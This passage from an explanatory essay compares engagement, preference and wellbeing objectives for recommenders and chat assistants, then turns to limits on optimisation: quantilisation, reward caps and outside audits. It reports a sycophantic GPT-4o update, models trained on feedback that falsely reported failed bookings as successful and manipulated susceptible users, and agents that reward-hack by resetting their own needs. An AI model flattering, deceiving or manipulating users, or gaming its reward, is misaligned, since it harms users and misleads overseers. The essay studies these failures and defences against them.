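In that model the company chooses the content, whereas most of what appears on a real platform comes from people who want it to recommend their work. In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024), each creator decides how much to invest in quality and how much in tricks such as sensational headlines. Both raise engagement. Tricks are the cheaper way to do it, but they make the content worse for users. In the simplest version,

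User's benefit = quality − tricks/*t* + *α*

where *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks and *α* is the baseline benefit, meaning what the user gets from content that nobody put any effort into. Users refuse anything with a negative benefit, and the platform recommends the most engaging item that they would accept.

Suppose the baseline benefit *α* is 1, tricks take no effort and all users are equally tolerant. Under engagement ranking, if an item leaves users with any benefit, a rival can add a few more tricks and take its place, so competition pushes the benefit down to 0. If the platform picks at random among acceptable items, creators gain nothing from tricks or quality, so they make no effort and users get the baseline of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random recommendation whenever all users are equally tolerant and the baseline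 is positive, even if tricks take effort. If the baseline is zero or less, users get no benefit from either method.

With two kinds of user, engagement ranking can do better than random recommendation if the groups' tolerances are not too far apart, but can do worse if they are. When it does better, this is probably because content the fussier group barely accepts still benefits the more tolerant group, and because competition for the top place gives creators a reason to improve quality, which random recommendation does not.

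This result is about incentives and doesn't justify shuffling a real feed, which would contain a lot of spam. Immorlica and colleagues also show that, when users vary enough, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, because it changes what creators choose to make. Ranking by quality is difficult, though, because a platform can't observe quality directly.

### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

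Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows the difference that engagement ranking made, in standard deviations.

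| What participants rated | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

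Users only slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, although Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. On politics, the algorithm did worse than no ranking and mostly selected for anger.

One remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing each person's ten favourites from the roughly twenty tweets, which reduced anger and increased happiness. But the new feeds were less hostile mainly because they dropped tweets that attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore produce feeds that never contradict their readers.

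The audit covered one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The simulation is a weak test of what a platform could do with all its tweets, because it drew on only twenty, half of them already selected for engagement. Users may also want to see tweets that don't benefit them.

### People who left social media

In both theoretical models, users judge correctly whether a visit is worth making, so nobody would gain by quitting. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments that tested this before the 2020 American election. The combined sample was 35,000 people, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You* (2025). Some participants deactivated their accounts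 for six weeks, and the control group did so for only the first week.

Allcott and colleagues combined happiness, depression and anxiety into one index. Six weeks without Facebook improved it by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram by 0.041. If scores follow a bell curve, the Facebook effect would move the median person to about the 52nd percentile. An exploratory analysis suggests that people over 35 account for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect.

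So people were regularly using products that made them feel slightly worse on average. That counts against treating use as proof of benefit, although the effect is small and people don't use Facebook only to improve their mood. Someone may accept a little more anxiety to get news of her grandchildren. The weeks before a presidential election may also be an unusually bad time to be on social media. On the other hand, a person who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay, so the experiments cannot show what would happen if the whole group quit together.

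### Re-ordering the feed

Other researchers have changed the ranking while people stayed on the platform. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises two recent trials on X. In 2025, Piccardi and colleagues moved posts expressing partisan hostility down people's feeds for ten days. The gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. In 2026, Gauthier and colleagues switched users between the ranked feed and a chronological one. The switch had mixed effects on engagement and political opinions but did not change hostility between the parties.

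Stray and colleagues ran a larger trial themselves, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. A browser extension gave some participants the ordinary feeds and others one of five alternatives. Two of these ranked constructive posts higher, and one of them also ranked insults and outrage lower. Another added news from reliable sources. The remaining two replaced political posts, one with posts likely to interest both parties and the other with posts that broke political stereotypes.

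Across all five, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth narrowed by 1.5 points, roughly as much as it usually grows in two and a half years, partly because participants became cooler towards their own side. They spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The trial found no effect on wellbeing. Participants rated their experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly in the groups that saw added news or content that broke stereotypes.

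The extra time users spent on X suggests that the platform's own ranking did not maximise engagement. It also means a company can sometimes improve a social outcome without losing business. But reducing hostility did not improve wellbeing, and people liked their feeds slightly less, so an objective based on any one of these measures would have missed the others.

The effects are small, and because the trial tested ten main outcomes, a single result at the usual 5% threshold is weaker evidence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people read social media on their phones, and creators had no reason to change what they posted. A platform that adopted one of these rankings for everyone might therefore see larger effects, as Stray and colleagues expect.

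### Where personalisation helps

This evidence does not show that personalisation itself is harmful. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues that compared personalised product rankings with a single list of bestsellers. Personalisation brought shoppers substantial gains, though some gained much more than others. Economists usually estimate such gains from what people buy, so the result depends on the assumption that people choose what benefits them. That assumption is safer when people compare and pay for a product, such as a sofa, than when they watch the next video in a stream.

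Engagement ranking can also personalise too little. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a platform that shows two items at a time, each either popular or niche. Suppose everyone values a popular item at 1, on average, while one user in ten values a niche item at 9 and the rest value it at −1. If a niche fan sees two popular items, their formulas give an 84% chance that she picks one, and an average benefit of 1.9. Replacing one of them with a niche item raises the chance to nearly 100% and the benefit to 9.0. Her benefit grows almost fivefold, but the platform gains less than a fifth in engagement, because a click counts the same however much she values the item.

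When a niche item takes one of the two recommendation slots, users who aren't niche fans become less likely to click. If niche fans are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by never trying to identify them. Besbes and colleagues instead propose showing one item of each kind until a user's choices reveal her taste. For a platform that values future visits almost as much as present ones, this lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises users' benefit by 53%. The result doesn't depend on users lacking self-control, and the platform never has to measure welfare.

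A recommender can also withhold suggestions, though scoring it on clicks doesn't reward this. Uğurel and Yabe consider suggestions for outings, where a disappointing restaurant across town wastes the user's petrol and evening. Their system would make a suggestion only if the chance that the enjoyment outweighs the money and time spent passes a set threshold.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Chat assistants also learn from user response. The best-documented case of this going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

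OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In its second explanation, it said that it trains such models with several reward signals at once, and that this update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI found that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

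A small example shows how that can happen without anyone choosing flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs have a weight of *w* and the main signal 1 − *w*, the totals are

Honest reply: 0.8 − 0.3*w*

Flattering reply: 0.5 + 0.4*w*

Honest answers score higher than flattering ones only when *w* is below about 0.43. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse what the model learns, even though each signal is reasonable by itself. A thumbs-down, for example, usually means that something went wrong.

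*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that a few testers found the model slightly "off" before release, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users responded well to the new version in comparison tests. Those tests measured much the same thing as the training signal, so they were unlikely to expose its faults. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had criticised OpenAI's first explanation as thin, but he compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure.

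OpenAI said that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT every week, and promised more ways for users to adjust it. Users complained loudly because the flattery was crude. A model that agreed with them only slightly too often might have kept its good test results and stayed in use.

### Learning whom to manipulate

In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models directly on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In a booking task, the trained model learned to report failed bookings as successful. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving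 normally with almost everyone else.

A model can gain a higher average rating by manipulating only the users who are susceptible, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose everyone rates a sound reply 0.70, while the susceptible 2% of users rate a manipulative reply 0.95 and the rest rate it 0.20. Manipulating everyone gives an average of 0.215, so training would eliminate that behaviour. Manipulating only the 2% gives 0.705, and a company comparing averages would see a slightly better model. Someone reading conversations at random would find the problem in one out of fifty.

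The researchers also tried adding safety training and filtering out bad examples with another model. These helped in some cases, but in others the model manipulated users more subtly. A path-specific objective would in principle remove the incentive to change users, if the developer could estimate how users would have felt had the system not changed them.

Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, and the researchers built the susceptible ones to respond well to manipulation. The experiment therefore shows what training on ratings rewards, but not how often deployed assistants behave this way. Anderson and colleagues, who propose an opt-in wellbeing mode for chat assistants, cite evidence from real people. In one study, participants readily followed an assistant's personal advice, but their wellbeing did not improve. In another, sycophantic models made people more dependent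 on the assistant and less inclined to act considerately towards others. However, Anderson and colleagues also note that people complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became colder.

### Stated aims and a wellbeing mode

Developers of chat assistants now say that they do not aim to capture users' attention. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cared less about time spent in ChatGPT than about whether people left having done what they came for. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. These aims differ clearly from X's published formula, but an outsider cannot tell from stated aims which signals go into training or how much each one counts.

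Anderson and colleagues would require a provider that advertises a wellbeing mode to state whether each of its modes aims at engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term results. The provider would also publish test results showing how often the model agrees with users and how that changes after updates. It would judge the wellbeing mode partly by contacting willing users days or weeks after a conversation, using established questionnaires on life satisfaction and questions about regret and progress.

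Their example is a user who keeps asking whether a man's ambiguous messages mean he is interested in her. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer and may be true. But if the assistant says it every night for a month, it can keep her from facing the situation, even though each reply would earn a good rating. To train against this, a developer could compare whole conversations by how people felt about them later, which is expensive. It would be cheaper to reward single replies for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. Researchers would first have to check that those features lead to better results.

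Critics may object that an assistant with this objective would be intrusive or moralising, and that people would stop using it. Anderson and colleagues answer that the ordinary mode would remain the default and that users could overrule any advice. This protects people who do not want a coach, but it does much less for someone whose main problem is seeking constant reassurance, since she is unlikely to choose the mode that withholds it. Anderson and colleagues also concede that labels and default settings can steer people even when they are free to choose.

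Feedback collected later is harder to game than a thumbs-up, but it can still be gamed. An assistant scored on regret can lower it by helping people make better decisions or by persuading them that their bad ones were fine. People who left in anger or despair may not answer the follow-up, which would improve the average score.

### Trials that could settle the question

The best test would randomly assign people to different objectives for a year or more and have an independent organisation measure their welfare. For a feed, one group could see posts ranked by engagement, another posts ranked by what they say they want, and a third posts in chronological order. The organisation would need to follow both people who quit the platform and those who stayed. With participants' consent, it could also ask a friend or partner how they were doing, since an optimiser that affects someone's mood may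 also affect their answers.

Such a trial would need about 4,400 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the Facebook effect (0.06 standard deviations). In the trial by Stray and colleagues, 16,823 people answered the first survey and 3,739 answered the last. With similar losses, each group would need to start with about 20,000 people. Assigning whole towns or networks of friends to the same feed would capture the effects people have on one another, but would require even more participants.

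Trials of chat assistants should report results for the worst-affected users as well as the average. If an assistant harms 2% of people by half a standard deviation and does nothing to the rest, the average falls by 0.01 standard deviations, and even a trial with 100,000 people in each group would often fail to detect that. Researchers could identify people at risk beforehand, such as those who are isolated or recovering from addiction, and recruit enough of them to study separately.

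Companies could also use the experiments they already run to check whether engagement tracks wellbeing. Each time a platform tests a change, it could record the effect on engagement and let outside surveyors measure the effect on wellbeing in a sample of the same users. If the two moved together across hundreds of changes, engagement would be a reasonable guide to wellbeing for changes of that size. But in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, both can rise for a long time before they diverge, so the surveys would have to continue for as long as the company kept optimising.

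## One case scored under each objective, and what limits on optimisation add

In the invented care home, each objective can score the same five courses of action. This allows a cleaner comparison than hospitals, health services and social media feeds, which differ in too many ways to show which kind of objective works best. In the table, the reported-wellbeing column gives the change from the home's starting mean of 5.0. The other entries are reasoned from the definitions of the objectives and have not been tested by experiment. The preference and capability columns count everyone who lived in the home at the start of the year, and assume the assistant estimates their wants and options accurately.

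| Course of action | Reported wellbeing | Final preferences | Initial informed preferences | Process rule with consent | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better care | +0.5 | Gain | Gain | Allowed | Gain |
| Moving out the twenty lowest | +0.75 | Gain or loss | Gain or loss | Forbidden unless they agree | Probably a loss |
| Teaching residents to expect less | +2.0 | Gain | No change | Allowed only if open | No change |
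| Coaching their answers | +3.0 | No change | No change | Forbidden | No change |
| Sedation | +3.5 | Gain | Loss | Forbidden without consent and a medical reason | Large loss |
| What still gets through | All four bad courses | Making people easier to satisfy | Sacrificing a few for the rest | Polite neglect | Unused options and dependence |

Better care scores lowest on reported wellbeing because it is the only course that has to improve anyone's life to raise its score, so this objective rules out none of the four bad courses.

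Final preferences are what each resident wants at the end of the year. Better care raises the score by satisfying more of them. Moving out the twenty raises it if the other eighty gain more than the twenty lose. Lowering residents' expectations also raises it, because modest wants are easier to satisfy. Sedation does too if a drowsy resident wants only to stay as she is. Coaching doesn't raise the score, because it changes what residents say without changing what they want.

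A resident's initial informed preferences are what she wanted before the assistant started, corrected for facts she didn't know. Better care scores well, except for improvements she has yet to learn to enjoy. Lowering her expectations gains nothing because her original wants still count, and coaching satisfies none of them. Sedation scores badly because most residents did not want to spend their days asleep. But the assistant could still move the twenty out against their will if that raised the total score, and it would do little for a resident who had already given up hope of a walk.

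The process rule forbids staff to drug, move or mislead residents without their informed agreement, or to interfere with the survey. The twenty can stay if they want to. Discouraging remarks meant to lower expectations break the rule, but an honest class on accepting old age does not. Coaching counts as interference, and sedation needs both consent and a medical reason. The rule allows better care but gives nobody a reason to provide it, so a home could comply fully and still leave its residents bored and lonely.

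Under the capability objective, better care scores well if it widens what residents can do, but scores little if it is only kinder. The twenty would probably lose friends and familiar places by moving, and many capability measures give extra weight to people with few options. Lowering expectations and coaching answers do not change anyone's options, while sedation removes nearly all of them. The home could still score well for facilities that nobody uses, or for an assistant that residents can no longer manage without. The objective would also count against sedating the dying woman who wants to be sedated.

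If the assistant learned about preferences or capabilities from a questionnaire, coaching would become a gain in those columns too.

### Searching less hard

Since every objective leaves some gap, another approach is to limit how hard the optimiser searches. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand, in which a system can produce three replies.

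| Reply | How often the system produces it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Of the two common replies, the better one scores higher, so the score looks sound in ordinary use. But the highest score belongs to the rare third reply, which is the worst. A common way to use such a score is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the system produces *n* replies and keeps the one that scores highest. With these figures, a little selection helps and a lot does harm:

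| Replies sampled | Chance of ending with the third | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.74 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under standard assumptions the true quality changes direction at most once as this kind of selection gets stronger. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best stopping point, which their algorithm can find. But the algorithm needs examples where both the score and the true quality are known, and the care home's owner has only survey answers.

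The designer may know that a safe limit exists without knowing where it is. Marklund and colleagues find that a suitably limited agent can still be useful, a result they call Goldilocks' Law, and this can hold even when the score carries very little information about what the designer wants. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers halting the development of a system's desires before they fit a flawed reward too closely. It finds no clean answer, because those desires may then generalise poorly to situations the system has never met.

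Sampling more replies can do harm only because the score has a gap. If the third reply had scored 0.40 instead of 0.64, more sampling would always have helped.

### Picking from the best tenth of ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise limit called quantilisation, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as what care staff do and how often. The system ranks these actions by score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks from them at random, in proportion to how common they are. If D(*a*) is how often staff take action *a*, the system's chance of taking it is at most

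Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*) / *q*

Suppose staff respond to a distressed resident with sedation 1% of the time, and *q* is 10%. The assistant can then choose sedation at most 10% of the time (1% / 10%), and it reaches that limit because sedation has the highest score. An ordinary maximiser would choose sedation every time, and so would a quantiliser with *q* at 1%. A quantiliser never chooses an action that staff never take.

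The bound is less reassuring when several bad actions outscore good care. If staff also coach answers 2% of the time, discourage residents 3% of the time and arrange unwanted moves 1% of the time, the four bad actions make up 7% of ordinary behaviour. All four fall in the top tenth, so the assistant would choose one of them 70% of the time.

Hidden harm can grow by the same factor of 1/*q*. If each sedation does 20 points of harm that the survey misses, ordinary staff behaviour does an average of 0.2 points of hidden harm per decision, and a quantiliser with *q* at 10% could do 2 points. To be sure of improving on the staff, the quantiliser would have to raise the visible score by more than 1.8 points. *When to use quantilization* concludes that copying people is often better, unless some fairly common actions score much higher than average.

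Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much good the score can miss. A quantiliser with *q* at 10% discards nine-tenths of ordinary behaviour, and the discarded part might include something very valuable that the survey doesn't measure, such as sitting with a frightened resident at night. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only copying ordinary behaviour has a guarantee.

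Carey tested quantilisers in three simple games, using human play as the ordinary behaviour. In one, a pinball game, a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. Systems that maximised the stated score exploited it in all three games, and the quantilisers did better on the true goal. Compared with plain imitation, one quantiliser did much better in a hopping game, but quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game for which the theory offered a guarantee.

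Repeated choices weaken the protection. If staff have a 1% chance of sedating a resident each day, independently of other days, the chance that they do so three days running is one in a million. For a quantiliser that chooses afresh each day and sedates at the 10% limit, the chance is one in a thousand. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and shows that the computation remains manageable.

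The result also depends on how staff behave now. If they already sedate 10% of the time, a *q* of 10% lets the assistant sedate every time.

AI companies use a softer version of the same idea when they penalise a model for moving too far from an earlier base model. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows that such a penalty can guarantee an improvement when the score and the true goal are correlated in the base model's behaviour. In four tests, including a simulation of blood-glucose control, penalising differences in the situations the system reached worked better than penalising differences in its individual actions.

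A base model that merely predicts trustworthy people offers less protection. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a careful predictor in an unfamiliar situation cannot rule out actions those people would never take. A capable system can exploit that uncertainty. In theory, it could wait for something unprecedented to happen and then pursue its score almost freely.

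### A reward that runs out

Designers can also cap the reward, so that cheating can earn only so much. Metoyer, in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026), tested whether a cap keeps an agent on its task. In a small grid world, agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had three artificial needs, for new views, picking things up and opening doors, each starting at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The total drive D is the sum of the squared needs, which starts at 0.75, and each step's extra reward is the fall in D. Over an episode the intermediate values cancel:

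(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … = D₀ − D_end ≤ 0.75

Reaching the goal earned up to 1 point more. Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero. Across four settings, agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. On a second task, the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20. In one setting, he charged agents for each use of the reset:

| Price per use | Runs that learned the task, of 20 |
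|---|---|
| Free | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 |
| No reset available | 20 |

In the same setting, agents with no need-based reward learned the task in 11 of 20 runs, so agents did worse with a satisfaction signal they could raise on their own than with no such signal.

This failure was not the highest-scoring behaviour. On every layout Metoyer checked, an agent could use the reset once or twice, still reach the goal and earn at least 1.46 points, about twice what the trained agents earned. He suggests, but did not test, that almost random behaviour kept the needs low and earned nearly as much as the cap allowed, and that these frequent small rewards made it hard for the agents to learn from the rare reward for reaching the goal. A cap can therefore remove the incentive to abandon a task without ensuring that the system learns to do it.

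Nine of Metoyer's 23 hypotheses failed. He had expected agents to keep using the reset with a penalty of 0.1 and to keep failing the task. He also expected agents with the reset to learn the task partly and then lose it, but most never learned it. Needs that refill did not speed up learning. Other failed hypotheses concerned "farming", in which an agent keeps dropping a key and picking it up again for the reward. A formula for predicting farming failed, as did the theory that it sets in before an agent first finds the goal. Farming did not persist in the second task, and larger bonuses did not affect it as predicted. A control reward given only once also appeared to produce farming, but the classification rule was at fault. A standard rescaling step in training did not increase repeated use of the reset, because every agent with the reset used it repeatedly anyway.

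The experiments used two small tasks and one learning algorithm, so the penalty that worked there is weak evidence about what would work in other systems. But the care home's figures show why a cap and a penalty work well together. If the owner gives no credit above 5.5, better care ties with all four bad courses, and even a tiny penalty on each of them puts better care ahead. Without the cap, the penalty would have to exceed 2.5 points for coaching and 3 for sedation. With the cap at 6.5, which better care cannot reach, a penalty of less than 1 point would leave coaching ahead. However, the low cap gives the assistant no reason to raise wellbeing beyond 5.5.

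### A measure taken by someone else

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* recommends combining limits on the search with changes to the reward, because limiting the search does not fix an unreliable score, and even a better score may fail under a very strong search. The care home's owner could keep reported wellbeing as the target, continue to count everyone who lived there at the start, and add three protections. The first is to have outsiders measure wellbeing.

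In the United States, CMS publishes the share of each nursing home's long-stay residents who receive antipsychotic drugs, which can act as a "chemical restraint", and uses that figure in the home's star rating. Homes used to supply this information themselves, and in 2021 a federal inspector general reported that it might be inaccurate. Jessie McGill, in a digest for care providers, describes concerns that the homes' reports missed drugs prescribed outside a seven-day window, and that homes might be overusing diagnoses that exclude residents from the count.

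CMS (2025) therefore decided to add insurance claims to the homes' own reports. The change took effect on 28 January 2026, according to *SNF ASP Policy Letter 26-001* from California's health department (DHCS). It also introduced errors. WHCA's *CMS Updates Long Stay Antipsychotic Measure Calculation* reports that CMS had wrongly included some residents with a history of schizophrenia. AHCA/NCAL's *Hospice Exclusion Correction Announced for the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure* describes a similar mistake with hospice patients, which affected about 2% of the residents counted. A convenient diagnosis may also still remove a resident from the measure.

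In the invented home, outside interviewers could arrive unannounced and compare their results with the home's own survey. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) uses a similar comparison on simulated agents, counting it as tampering when the feedback an agent observes differs from the true feedback by more than a set amount. But interviews cost money, and small samples are noisy. If residents' answers typically differ from the average by 2 points, the average of 25 randomly chosen residents out of 100 will typically be off by about 0.35, which could hide much of the 0.5 that better care adds. Outside interviewers would also record sedated residents as calm.

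### Fixed limits and a floor

The second protection is a set of fixed limits, such as bans on deception and on drugging or moving residents without their consent. These forbid sedating residents to raise the score, and they forbid secret discouragement. But they also rule out some acts of kindness. A woman with advanced dementia who is terrified every evening cannot consent to a sedative, so she goes without one unless the rule lets someone decide for her. A strict ban on deception would stop a carer from playing along when she says her late husband is at work. As Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan note, constraints shift the difficulty from designing the reward to specifying the constraints.

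A capability floor would require that no resident be able to do less at the end of the year than at the start, except through her own choice or because of her illness. The home could not close the garden and then persuade residents that they never liked it. Unlike a capability score, a floor gives the home no credit for adding trivial options, such as more television channels. But it could force the home to maintain a garden that nobody uses when residents would rather have another nurse at night. Somebody must also judge how much of a resident's decline her illness caused, and the home has an incentive to blame the illness.

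All three protections would still allow the honest class on accepting old age. If the class raised reported wellbeing towards 7.0, the assistant would prefer it to better care, which scores 5.5, and the home would have less reason to improve anything else.

Quantilisation works much better after the fixed limits have removed forbidden actions. The best tenth of what remains would consist mostly of good care, whereas 70% of the assistant's choices were bad without the limits. But quantilisation is slow to adopt new kinds of care. If staff would try an excellent new kind of care once in 10,000 decisions, a quantiliser with *q* at 10% would try it at most about once in 1,000, however good the evidence for it.

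Designers could also make the assistant ask a person before it does anything new. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that judges each plan by its worst result under the explanations of the world it finds most plausible, and sometimes hands the decision to a mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with suitable settings, the agent will very probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even one nobody thought to forbid. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often. The ideal version requires too much computation to run. The approach would also offer the residents little protection from sedation, because sedation is no longer new once a nurse has sedated someone.
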